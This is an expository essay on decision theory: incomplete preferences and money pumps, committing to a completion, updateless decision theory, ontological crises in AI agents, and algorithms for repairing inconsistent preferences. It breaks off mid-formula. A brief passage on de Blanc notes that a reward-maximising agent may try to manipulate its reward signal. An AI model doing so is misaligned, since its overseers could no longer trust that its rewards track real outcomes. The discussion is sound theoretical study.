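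Gustafsson considers a similar policy, on which an agent sticks to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he doubts that it does. At offer 4 the agent chooses between A+ and B−. Her only reason for planning to refuse B− was that she could have had B, which is no longer available. Taking B− would make her refusal of B look foolish, but by then she can't undo that refusal, and it shouldn't affect her choice.

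This may be right about what she is rationally required to do at that moment, but the cellist wants to know whether vague preferences will leave her worse off. If she reliably keeps to the policy, this pump gives her no reason to think they will. Honouring sunk costs is usually a mistake because people give up something they now want for the sake of the past. She never has to do that under the policy, at least when she knows which trades are coming.

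An agent who always refuses career A after swapping A+ for B need not prefer B to A, because she might have chosen either if she had never held A+. Her choice depends on which careers she held earlier, so a utility function that ranks only careers cannot reproduce it.

The policy does require her to remember some of what she has refused. Once she has refused A+, she can forget an earlier refusal of A, but if she forgets A+, she may accept A years later and complete the pump. With a completion, she doesn't need to remember any refusals. If u₁ has a weight of 0.3, B ranks highest, so she exchanges A+ for B and stays there. At 0.4 or 0.5, she never gives up A+. Not having to remember is a real advantage of having a utility function, but a modest one for somebody who changes career once or twice.

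Thornley's policy has a more serious problem when the agent can't foresee her options. Suppose she exchanges A+ for B, the philosophy department closes without warning, and she has to choose between A and unemployment. Each is worse than A+, so the policy, read literally, rules out both options. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) avoids this with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first finds the plans that her preferences allow now, then discards any that were worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. The rule is a partial tie-breaker and never overrides a preference, so she takes A, the legal job.

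Petersen proves that an agent who follows the rule never carries out a plan when another available plan was better by its own preferences. The result also holds when chance affects what happens, if the agent can assign probabilities. The agent can still have regrets because of options it never imagined, but so can an agent with complete preferences.

A subtler worry is that each refusal rules something out, so a long enough series of refusals might leave the agent behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen shows that this has a limit if options divide into classes such that the agent can compare everything within a class and nothing across classes. However many choices the agent faces, it can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are classes. If the only options are A, A+ and B, law forms one class and philosophy another. But if a high enough salary would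 make law better than philosophy, the options no longer divide into such classes, because the agent can compare that very well-paid legal career with both A and B, although it cannot compare A with B. Petersen's guarantee does not cover such preferences, which most people probably have about work.

### Committing to a completion in advance

An agent with vague preferences might gain by giving them up, even if she need not lose anything by keeping them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that she would gain. Wentworth had earlier held that there was nothing wrong with such preferences, but withdraws that view in the essay.

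Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who have to share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. Both like plain cheese least and sausage best. In between, their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom and rank neither against anchovy. This is the pattern of A+, A and B, with John as u₁ and David as u₂. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

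Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract that John and David sign before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up, so the contract may need to involve chance.

As a simplified example, suppose the pair starts with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and receives at most one offer. If they have mushroom, they have a 20% chance of being offered anchovy, and if they have anchovy, they have a 60% chance of being offered pepperoni. When both use their vetoes, John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. When both give up their vetoes, the pair ends with mushroom 40% of the time and with anchovy and pepperoni 30% of the time each. John's expected utility rises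 to 2, but David's falls to 1.9, so David won't sign.

If John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/3, the pair ends with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 50% and pepperoni 10%. Anchovy is as likely as at the start, and ten percentage points have moved from mushroom to pepperoni. John's expected utility is 1.6 and David's is 2.1, so both gain. If the draw leaves David with his veto, the pair prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom and won't trade either for the other. A utility function that scores anchovy and pepperoni equally describes these preferences well enough.

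When the agent is a single person, John and David represent two sides of her. The claim is that she can serve both sides better by deciding in advance how she will choose.

In a comment on the essay, Thornley blames the veto rule rather than the gap in the preferences. An agent who knows that an offer of pepperoni will follow can accept anchovy without completing its preferences. An agent who does not look ahead never learns that pepperoni was available, so missing it gives the agent no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their pair is oddly inconsistent, since it ignores the future when trading but plans for it when signing the contract. They suggest that this fits cases where something else, such as a designer or evolution, shapes an agent's preferences beforehand.

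Thornley adds that even such a designer gains only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose an agent chooses once between A and B without looking ahead. In half of all cases, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, and in the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, a slightly improved B. Whichever option the designer commits the agent to, the agent misses an improvement half the time. If the first kind of case occurs 60% of the time instead, committing the agent to B reduces the misses to 40%, but only foresight can reduce them further.

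Wentworth replies that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley would have the agent treat the uncertain future as a lottery. If the agent holds A, and trading A for B gives it a 50% chance of getting A+ later, then the trade is a lottery with equal chances of A+ and B. The lottery scores 8 on u₁ and 6.5 on u₂, while A scores 10 and 4. Neither option scores higher on both functions, so either choice is acceptable.

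In the pizza case, though, using both vetoes is a bad plan by both John's and David's utilities. An agent who followed Thornley's advice and compared whole plans, including randomised ones, would reject it before the first offer arrived. The agent would then have a fixed plan for handling offers, which is close to what Wentworth and Lorell recommend. Thornley disagrees with them about whether having such a plan amounts to having complete preferences.

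Wentworth raises the same issue in a comment on Petersen's essay. An agent that follows Petersen's rule first picks a plan and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the rule only moves the completion to the start. Petersen replies that an agent who picks B from A, A+ and B need not prefer B to A+, since it might pick A+ next time. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer water. Petersen seems right that picking a plan doesn't change what the agent values, and Wentworth seems right that the agent then acts as though its preferences were complete. The cellist could use such a plan to guide her choices without accepting it as a statement of her values.

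The gain from committing also depends on being able to trade in both directions. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay imagines two people on a desert island who expect a boat that can save only one of them. Neither would sign a contract that might send the other home. Wentworth concedes that an agent gains nothing by settling its preference about a trade that can never happen. Careers are an intermediate case, since a cellist who spends years in medical school can't easily trade back. Other readers object that contracts may take a lot of resources to make, or that the agent may dislike the process of completing its preferences.

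Committing early also means fixing the trade-offs when the agent knows least about them. A commenter on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* gives the example of designing a vase. The designer cares about weight, cost, strength, size and perhaps fifty other things, and a computer can optimise the design only after someone has combined them into a single score. But the designer learns which trade-offs are acceptable by holding and comparing different vases. Wentworth and Lorell partly allow for this by saying that the contract will probably have to permit updating, but the more updating it permits, the less it settles in advance.

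### Two rules for choosing with a set of utility functions

An agent who makes no commitment still needs to know which options she may choose. Maximality permits an option if she prefers none of the available alternatives to it. E-admissibility permits an option if at least one function in her set scores it at least as high as every alternative.

If an agent can choose among A, A+ and B, both rules permit A+, which scores highest on u₁, and B, which scores highest on u₂. Both rule out A because A+ is better. If only A and B are available, both rules permit either option. An agent who applies the rules to one swap at a time can therefore make both swaps in the pump. If she applies them to whole plans, she will not choose the plan that ends in A, since she could plan to keep A+.

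Maximality and E-admissibility differ over compromises. Let C be a post teaching legal philosophy at a law school, which scores 7 on u₁ and 6 on u₂. She does not prefer A+ to C, because A+ scores only 5 on u₂, and she does not prefer B to C, because B scores only 5 on u₁. Maximality therefore permits C. E-admissibility rules C out, because A+ scores higher on u₁ and B scores higher on u₂.

There is a case for ruling out C, though it may seem harsh to reject a sensible compromise. A fair coin toss between A+ and B scores 8 on u₁ and 6.5 on u₂, beating C on both. If she can toss a coin and counts doing so as an option, maximality also rules out C.

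E-admissibility has its own defect, since it can give different answers for the same preferences. Suppose the law school improves its offer until C scores 8 on u₁ and 7 on u₂. C is still not the best option on either function. But we can add weighted averages of u₁ and u₂ to the set without changing any of her preferences. With a weight of 0.3 on u₁, C scores 7.3, against 6.8 for A+ and 7.1 for B. So the rule permits C if the set includes the averages and forbids it otherwise. The obvious remedy is always to include them. Maximality avoids the problem because it depends only on her preferences between options.

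Either rule can narrow her choice, but when both A+ and B remain, she has to pick one of them without further guidance.

### Is expected utility a norm of rationality?

The coin toss also raises a problem for vague preferences that is unrelated to exploitation. Take C at its original scores of 7 and 6. The agent prefers the toss to C, but she prefers neither possible result of the toss to C. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes an axiom that rules this out. It says that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Complete preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms always satisfy this one too. Lederman proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options cannot satisfy both this axiom and independence.

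One could take this as a reason to complete one's preferences. Lederman instead develops a theory that keeps the new axiom and gives up independence. In a companion paper, *Of marbles and matchsticks*, he asks whether a related puzzle shows that rationality requires completeness.

In another puzzle, one gamble gives her A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails, while a second gives her B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, she does not prefer the first gamble's prize to the second's. Yet the first gamble offers an even chance of law or philosophy with a rise, and the second offers the same chance without the rise. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should prefer the first gamble because it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. An agent represented by u₁ and u₂ already prefers the first gamble,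 since the rise adds a point to each prize, and therefore to the gamble's expected utility, on both functions.

A theory for agents with vague preferences can impose substantive requirements on them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, object that the orthodox theory classifies such agents as irrational and includes no guidance for them. They argue for revising the theory because incomplete preferences are very common in ordinary life.

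Thornley argues that no theorem shows, as writing on AI safety often claims, that any agent who fails to maximise expected utility is liable to choose options that are worse by its own lights. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern such losses. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The case that vague preferences lead to losses rests on money-pump arguments, whose premises people can and do reject.

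Rejecting the four-offer argument also weakens Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, the strong forms of independence and continuity, because they rely on completeness. His argument against circular preferences does not, and neither does his argument that Allais's pattern of choices is irrational. The policy of remembering refused options would not help the professor of 1955, who could stop paying the dean only by turning down a post he prefers. Someone with vague preferences therefore has good reason to avoid circular preferences, but the money-pump arguments have not shown that she must maximise expected utility.

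### Which completion to adopt

Even if Gustafsson is right, or Wentworth and Lorell are, that the agent ought to complete her preferences, she has many completions to choose from. In the pizza case, if John gives up his veto, David can give up his with any probability from 1/6 to 2/3 and neither will be worse off than before. At 1/6, David gets the whole gain, with 2.15 for David and 1.5 for John. At 2/3, John gets the whole gain, with 1.8 for John and 2 for David. Wentworth and Lorell say they have not established which completion an agent would end up with in more complicated cases, and that the remaining problem is one of bargaining.

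John and David can bargain because each knows what he wants and can refuse to sign, but nobody can bargain on behalf of the functions in the cellist's set. Any value she adopts from 120 to 200 protects her equally well against money pumps if she applies it consistently. Yet she goes to medical school if she adopts 130 and plays the cello if she adopts 170. Making her preferences precise is therefore no more a reason to adopt 170 than to adopt 130.

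## What the utility function would have to rank

Suppose the cellist stops looking for a reason and writes 170 next to "orchestra seat". The phrase covers a seat among friends in a fine orchestra, a seat she loses to tendonitis after two seasons, and a seat so badly paid that she has to teach as well. She would not value these equally. A utility function's domain is the set of things it assigns numbers to, and whoever writes a formalisation has to specify that set.

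Short descriptions such as "orchestra seat" are easy to understand, but they leave out things the agent cares about. Thoma made this complaint about the table for a year on a boat. A complete physical description of the universe leaves out nothing, but people's preferences are about friends, pain and fairness, which don't appear in a list of particles and their positions.

### Worlds, experiences and programs

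An agent who cares how things really are might rank possible worlds, each a complete physical configuration of the universe. The utility function must then identify what the agent values from the physical description alone. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty and consciousness, the function must contain a detector for each, as Demski points out in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), and nobody can yet write either detector.

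The agent could instead rank histories of its own experience. According to de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, this is attractive because the possible sequences of perceptions stay the same however much the agent's picture of the world changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for changes in the world and the agent may try to manipulate it. A doctor who ranked only her own experiences would be as pleased with convincing forged reports of her patients' recovery as with genuine ones.

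*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a compromise for artificial agents. The designer writes specifications of the things that matter, and the agent looks for matching objects in whatever model of its environment it learns. The utility function is then about the environment, but the designer has to write a specification that will pick out friends, for example, before anyone knows what the model will contain.

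Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the universe as a computer program that runs the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine. The agent has preferences about how the program runs. Since it doesn't know which program the universe is, it needs preferences about a list of programs, P₁, P₂, P₃, and so on. In general, its utility function ranks vectors ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, where each Eᵢ is a complete history of what happens when Pᵢ runs.

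If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, a probability and a separate utility function for each program are enough. This condition fails for someone who wants a certain symphony to exist somewhere but sees little point in a second copy, because they care less about having it in one universe if another already has it.

The widest domain Wei Dai considers is all of mathematics. Max Tegmark hypothesises that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Wei Dai suggests making this the default setting for a general decision theory, because we cannot rule out the hypothesis and might also care about mathematical structures for their own sake. The agent would then have a utility function over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory.

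A wider domain makes the function less likely to omit something the agent cares about, but it also takes the function further from anything the cellist has ever had a preference about. Wei Dai's open problems include faithfully translating preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program, and mapping "fuzzy human preferences" onto mathematical structures. Defining utility as a single number that a specified process outputs removes the need for a domain, but the difficulty is then in specifying the process.

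### What updateless decision theory asks for

Wei Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory. Under most decision theories, an agent discards the possibilities its observations have ruled out and then chooses the best action for those that remain. An updateless agent still considers the ruled-out possibilities and chooses the response that does best across all possibilities, as if it were deciding in advance how to respond to each observation.

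Counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent must decide whether to hand over the $100. On tails, a predictor adds $10,000 to its balance if the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is always right, an agent whose strategy is to pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent whose strategy is to refuse has $100 either way. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss, so an agent who considers only the remaining possibilities refuses, while the updateless agent pays.

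The agent therefore evaluates strategies, each of which gives a response to every observation it might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out what must be specified before the theory can run, including every input the agent might receive, every output it might produce, the possible histories of each program, and a utility function. The coin case has only two strategies, but the number grows very quickly. Suppose the cellist will learn ten yes-or-no facts and then choose once between two options. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of facts, and a strategy lists a choice for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ strategies, a number with 309 digits. She could not hold even one of these lists in her head, and a real life involves far more than ten facts and one choice.

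If an agent had utilities for the histories that her strategies lead to, she could use the expected-utility formula to rank the strategies instead of comparing them directly. But she lacks those utilities, and each history is too long to read. One commenter on Wei Dai's essay compares this to engineering software, which can calculate how a building will behave once somebody enters the plan. People can use their preferences, but the full statement of them is too big for anyone to know, so nobody can enter it.

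More recent work on the theory and its relatives still takes the utility function as an input. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several versions of updateless decision theory for agents who maximise expected utility. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) describes a related theory as a search through all possible policy programs for the one that ends with the most utility. The cellist can't use such a search until somebody has specified what counts as utility.

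### Ontological crises

A domain that suits an agent now may no longer fit once the agent learns more. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it discovers that the things its preferences are about do not exist in its new picture of the world. De Blanc imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, and which understands temperature as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so its utility function no longer has anything to apply to.

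De Blanc's remedy is to find a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. A new state then has the utility of the old state φ maps it to. If φ spreads a new state over several old ones, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by probability.

To find φ, he considers models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a matrix Tˣ gives the chances of moving from any state to any other after action x, and a matrix A gives the chances of each observation in each state. The agent's possible actions and observations stay the same when its model changes, so they connect the old model (0) to the new one (1). De Blanc looks for φ, together with a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction that need not be an exact inverse, such that

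T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ and A₁ ≈ A₀φ,

and such that the same holds with the models exchanged. The first condition means that the agent could translate its situation into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the prediction back and be nearly right. The second means that both models lead it to expect nearly the same observations. A program starts from random maps and adjusts them to reduce the total mismatch, which it measures by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

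De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs matched the ends with the old ends, the second cell with the old second, the fourth with the old third, and the middle cell about equally with the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is the desired result.

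The translation looks less inevitable if the agent cares about every cell. Suppose the four old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, from left to right. The fourth column of the table applies de Blanc's map to these values, and the last column spaces the same range evenly.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Goal: right end only | Goal: further right, by the map | Goal: further right, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
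| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both columns rank the cells in the same order, but they rank gambles differently. Under the map, the second cell is better than an even chance of the first or third, which has an expected utility of 0.75. Under even spacing, the second cell and the gamble are equally good. The old preferences don't determine which ranking is right, because they were about a corridor that doesn't exist.

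De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only one class of models and is too slow for large ones, and its search found different maps in different runs. A more basic limitation is that it matches states by how they behave, and states that behave alike may differ in ways that matter. Suppose an agent thought that fish were automata, and its new model distinguishes fish that feel pain from fish that only flinch. If both kinds behave as the old model predicted, φ can match them with the same old state and give them the same utility. The agent's old utility function doesn't determine whether the pain should count.

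### The same problem for people

De Blanc notes that humans face ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how they resolve them. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubts that they have resolved the main one. The essay describes a robot that collects spare change around the house, with a world model made up of everyday objects. When a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the utility function crashes because its input is no longer a list of objects with shapes and colours.

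People's everyday models also contain things that do not appear in physics. We treat the amount of pain someone feels as a label attached to that person, and we can be selfish by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. Wei Dai thinks that we have coped with modern physics by keeping this everyday model and using physics only where it improves a prediction. So nobody has had to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain, or which constitute oneself. This approach may stop working if people can have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. The cellist wants a seat for herself, but her present preferences don't determine whether she would be satisfied if a copy of her got it instead.

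Several readers of the essay saw no crisis. One remarked that apples were no harder to eat after learning that they consist of atoms. Another argued that preferences about everyday objects already concern the real world, because the world produces our picture of it by a definite process, and we can feed the result into our value judgements. This seems right for apples, but it is less helpful where the picture itself is unsettled. When somebody asked for a concrete problem, the reply was to ask when a fetus begins to be able to feel pain, and whether animals can.

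Wei Dai also raises the possibility that there is no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled translation, but evolution assembled our models haphazardly, and perhaps no principled translation of them exists. A commenter replies that the problem seems to have too many answers rather than too few, since many translations would keep the robot collecting change in an ordinary house. The two positions are close, because if many translations fit equally well and nothing favours one of them, choosing one is arbitrary, as it was for the cellist with 120 and 200.

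The difficulty is easy to underestimate because, as *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes, writers on the subject typically choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The five-cell corridor is one such example.

### Demski's case against reductive utility

Demski thinks that the trouble starts with the choice of domain. The essay attacks a view that it calls reductive utility, which has three parts:

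1. An agent's beliefs are about which physical configuration of the universe is the actual one.
2. Its preferences are a utility function from those configurations to numbers.
3. The function is computable, which means that some program can take a description of a world and work out its utility to any desired precision in a finite time.

The last requirement excludes some simple preferences. Suppose your utility is 10 if you ever press a certain button and −10 if you never do. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day you press the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that computed this utility would have to output about −10 for the string of all zeros after reading finitely many digits. It would then give the same output for a string whose 1 comes just after those digits, although that world has utility 10, so no program can compute this utility function.

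Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, utilities attach to events, which are propositions that the agent can think about, such as "I get an orchestra seat". If A and B are events, so are "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". There need not be any complete worlds underneath, because it may always be possible to add detail to an event. Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks. The utilities only have to be consistent when the agent splits an event E by whether A is true:

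U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

Suppose the cellist values an orchestra seat at 170, thinks that one player in ten has to stop early because of an injury, and values a seat that ends that way at 80. A seat without an injury must then be worth 180 to her, since 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 80 = 170. She can split the event further or stop there, and she never has to evaluate a universe.

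The button isn't a problem either. Suppose you begin with a 1/2 chance of never pressing it, a 1/4 chance of pressing it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Your prospects are worth 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. Pressing is worth 10, so you press at once, without needing to inspect an infinite string.

Demski's preferred version goes further and drops the function. It uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims one cannot yet prove. The agent may revise its expectations of utility in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit through a series of bets. Demski admits that if delay has some real benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it.

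### Objections from readers

In a review published with the essay, the reviewer agrees that the problem of the domain is real but finds only a hint of a solution in the essay. A complete account would have to specify the language of the propositions, explain how the agent revises their desirability as it learns, and prove something useful about the result. The reviewer also denies that one has to give up utility functions, because an agent could keep a function over the everyday things it cares about and treat physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. The reviewer has a formal theory of this kind, infra-Bayesian physicalism, and grants that it has caveats.

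The reviewer also finds the button example unconvincing. If each day of delay brings a small reward, pressing tomorrow always beats pressing today, and never pressing is worst, so no strategy is best. The new framework also doesn't always make the calculation possible. Suppose somebody picks a computer program at random, and you press the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. You can work out the chance of a press on any given day, but the chance that you ever press is the chance that a random program eventually stops, which no algorithm can compute.

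Other readers questioned whether the framework describes how people think. One said that he judges an action by imagining what might happen, how likely it is and how good it would be, and that the framework seems to ignore these steps. Another replied that he just tries to picture the action, and notices no separate step of consulting his values. Introspection evidently won't settle this. Another objection was that the button needs only two outcomes, "pressed" and "not pressed", and that a function over those two is computable. Demski answered that an agent can observe only whether it has pressed the button so far, and that it can always add detail to its picture of the world.

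In the exchange most relevant to formalisation, Demski and the reviewer discuss whether anyone could finish one. Demski points out that people understand the same situation through different concepts, as an economist and a hippie might, and that reconciling the values in those concepts takes philosophical work that may never end. The reviewer sees no reason why a mathematical theory of rationality should do that work. In the reviewer's view, people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and we have to learn how they change for each person. Any function the cellist adopts is therefore provisional if Demski is right, and describes her at one moment if the reviewer is right.

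In the comments, Demski concedes that the essay doesn't really make a case against utility functions, and that it shows only that there is a plausibly more useful alternative to one view that includes them.

### Does the alternative remove the need for a formalisation?

A formalisation over events can use the cellist's own words, so she can read and judge it, which she could never do with a function over arrangements of quarks. That makes it easier to use and gives her a better basis for endorsing it.

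But the framework does not supply the comparisons she lacks. Jeffrey's theory also derives its numbers from preferences that satisfy certain axioms, as Easwaran notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. One axiom is completeness, which now applies to propositions, and she is no better able to compare "I get an orchestra seat" with "I get a hospital post" than before.

In this framework, the utility of an event depends on what the agent believes about it. If the cellist learns that two players in ten have to stop early, and she values each kind of seat as before, the utility of an orchestra seat falls from 170 to 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 80 = 160. A fixed list of events and their utilities would soon be out of date, so the formalisation she endorses would also need to include a set of probabilities and a rule for revising them.

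New concepts remain a problem too. Suppose she discovers that orchestra seats come in two equally common kinds that she had never distinguished. The consistency rule requires their utilities to average 170, so she could assign 170 to each, or 100 to one and 240 to the other. De Blanc's agent had to translate its old values into a new model. She can keep her old values and extend them, but her existing preferences don't determine how, just as the agent's old values didn't determine the translation. The alternative therefore still needs a formalisation, but over the propositions she can think about instead of whole worlds, and she has to supply the numbers herself.

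## Finding the consistent ordering closest to an agent's stated preferences

So far the cellist has tried to supply the missing numbers herself. She could instead list every comparison she is willing to make, leaving in any gaps and contradictions, and let someone find the consistent ordering that differs least from her list. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, is the fullest attempt at such a procedure. It uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as the standard of consistency, although niplav says in a shorter summary (2023) that this is purely for convenience and doesn't endorse them as the ideal of rationality.

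### Preferences as a graph

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. Here each point is an option, and an arrow from A to B means that the agent prefers A to B. If arrows run both ways between two options, the agent is indifferent between them, and if no arrow joins them, the agent does not rank them. A cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. In a consistent graph, the options are in a strict order, with an arrow from each option to every option below it.

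The professor in the 1955 example prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and C to A.

Changing one preference in such a cycle may not remove it. In an example by Katja Grace that niplav quotes, someone prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Noticing some wavering about oranges and pears, the person decides to value them equally. The preferences still form a cycle, because apples are better than bananas, which are as good as oranges, which are now as good as pears, which are better than apples.

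So niplav compares whole orderings. The distance between an agent's graph and a consistent one is the number of arrows that must be added or removed to turn one into the other. Reversing an arrow counts as two changes, because it removes one arrow and adds another. For the professor, the ordering A, B, C (best first) keeps two of his preferences and reverses the third, so its distance is 2. The orderings B, C, A and C, A, B also reverse one preference each. The other three orderings reverse two, so their distance is 4. Minimal editing therefore gives three orderings, each with a different job first.

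Gaps in the agent's stated preferences also lead to ties. In the choice between law, slightly better-paid law and philosophy, the agent's graph has only one arrow, from better-paid law to law. The method therefore returns a tie between the three completions that the weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gave.

### Finding the closest orderings

A strict ordering of n options always has N = n(n − 1)/2 arrows. Suppose the agent's graph has e arrows and a repair removes m of them. The repair then has to add N − (e − m) arrows, so the total number of changes is

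m + N − (e − m) = N − e + 2m.

Only m depends on which ordering we choose, so the closest orderings are those that remove the fewest stated preferences. We don't need to minimise the additions separately.

A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. The stepwise algorithm in niplav's essay first finds every feedback arc set of the smallest possible size. For each set, it removes those arrows and lists all the orderings that fit the remaining arrows. It builds each ordering by repeatedly taking an option that no remaining option beats and putting it next. The essay proves that this returns exactly the orderings at the smallest distance from the stated preferences.

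niplav's earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, includes a larger example with seven options, a to g. The agent prefers a to b and c to d, and has a cycle that runs from b through c, e, f and g back to b. Breaking the cycle takes one removal, which can happen in five places. Removing the arrow from b to c leaves 29 possible orderings, and the other four removals leave 4, 4, 6 and 6. In total, 49 of the 5,040 possible orderings tie for closest.

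Checking every ordering quickly becomes impractical, since ten options have about 3.6 million orderings and twenty have more than two billion billion. The stepwise algorithm has the same problem, because finding even one closest ordering is NP-hard. In the worst case, the time every known algorithm needs grows extremely fast with the number of options. This wouldn't matter for the professor, but it would for anyone who wanted to repair all of a person's preferences at once.

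### How many orderings tie

To see how common ties are, niplav generated every possible graph with up to five options and random samples of larger ones.

| Options | Graphs examined | Average number of closest orderings | Graphs with only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all 16 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | all 512 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | all 65,536 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | all 33,554,432 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 90,927 | 18.1 | 6% |
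| 7 | 1,580 | 36.4 | 4% |

The average number of orderings tied for closest roughly doubles with each new option. In the essay, niplav conjectured that it grows without limit but could not prove it. With seven options, the method still eliminates more than 99% of the 5,040 possible orderings, leaving an average of 36. That average also comes from graphs in which any arrow is as likely to be present as absent, and few people's preferences are that chaotic. Someone with firm views on most pairs would probably face fewer ties. But an agent who wants a formalisation because her preferences have gaps will get a tie for every gap that her other preferences don't close.

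One suggestion in the essay is to treat the tied orderings as voters and apply a voting rule to them. This doesn't help the professor. Two of his three orderings put A above B, two put B above C and two put C above A, so majority voting reproduces the cycle he started with. The Borda count, which gives a job one point for each job ranked below it, leaves all three tied.

Minimal editing protects the clearest parts of an agent's preferences. If the options divide into two groups and the agent prefers everything in the first to everything in the second, then every closest ordering ranks the whole first group above the second. Minimal editing is less reliable at preserving consistent preferences within smaller groups. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, yet contradict herself about food in general. Ideally, a repair would keep her ranking of the fruits,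 but niplav found preference graphs with only four options where no closest ordering preserves any of the largest consistent groups.

No method can guarantee a much better result. Suppose an agent has ten separate cycles like the professor's and prefers every option in one cycle to every option in the next. A largest consistent group takes one arrow from each cycle, so there are 3¹⁰ such groups. An ordering can keep at most two arrows from each cycle, so it can preserve at most 2¹⁰ of these groups. To preserve every group in at least one ordering, a method would have to return at least (3/2)¹⁰ orderings, which means at least 58 for thirty options. This minimum grows exponentially with the number of cycles.

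### Using the strength of preferences

Counting arrows gives a weak preference as much weight as a strong one. An alternative is to give up the preference that matters least. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) derives a ranking from repeated choices by reversing the less important preferences that cause intransitivities.

This requires some measure of preference strength. *Preference Regression* (Caradonna, 2021) uses the amount of money, or of some other good, that would compensate an agent for getting the worse of two options. The measure is consistent if three conditions hold: adding the same amount to both options never changes the preference between them, more money is always better, and some amount is always enough to compensate.

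Suppose the professor would need an extra $300 a year to take B instead of A, $200 to take C instead of B, and $100 to take A instead of C. In hundreds of dollars, his preferences have strengths 3, 2 and 1. If they were consistent, the first two would add up, and he would need $500 to take C instead of A. But he prefers C to A, and would need $100 to take A.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, developed a method for data of this kind, with incomplete ratings of films and websites in mind. It gives each option a score s and chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the stated strengths. For the professor, it minimises

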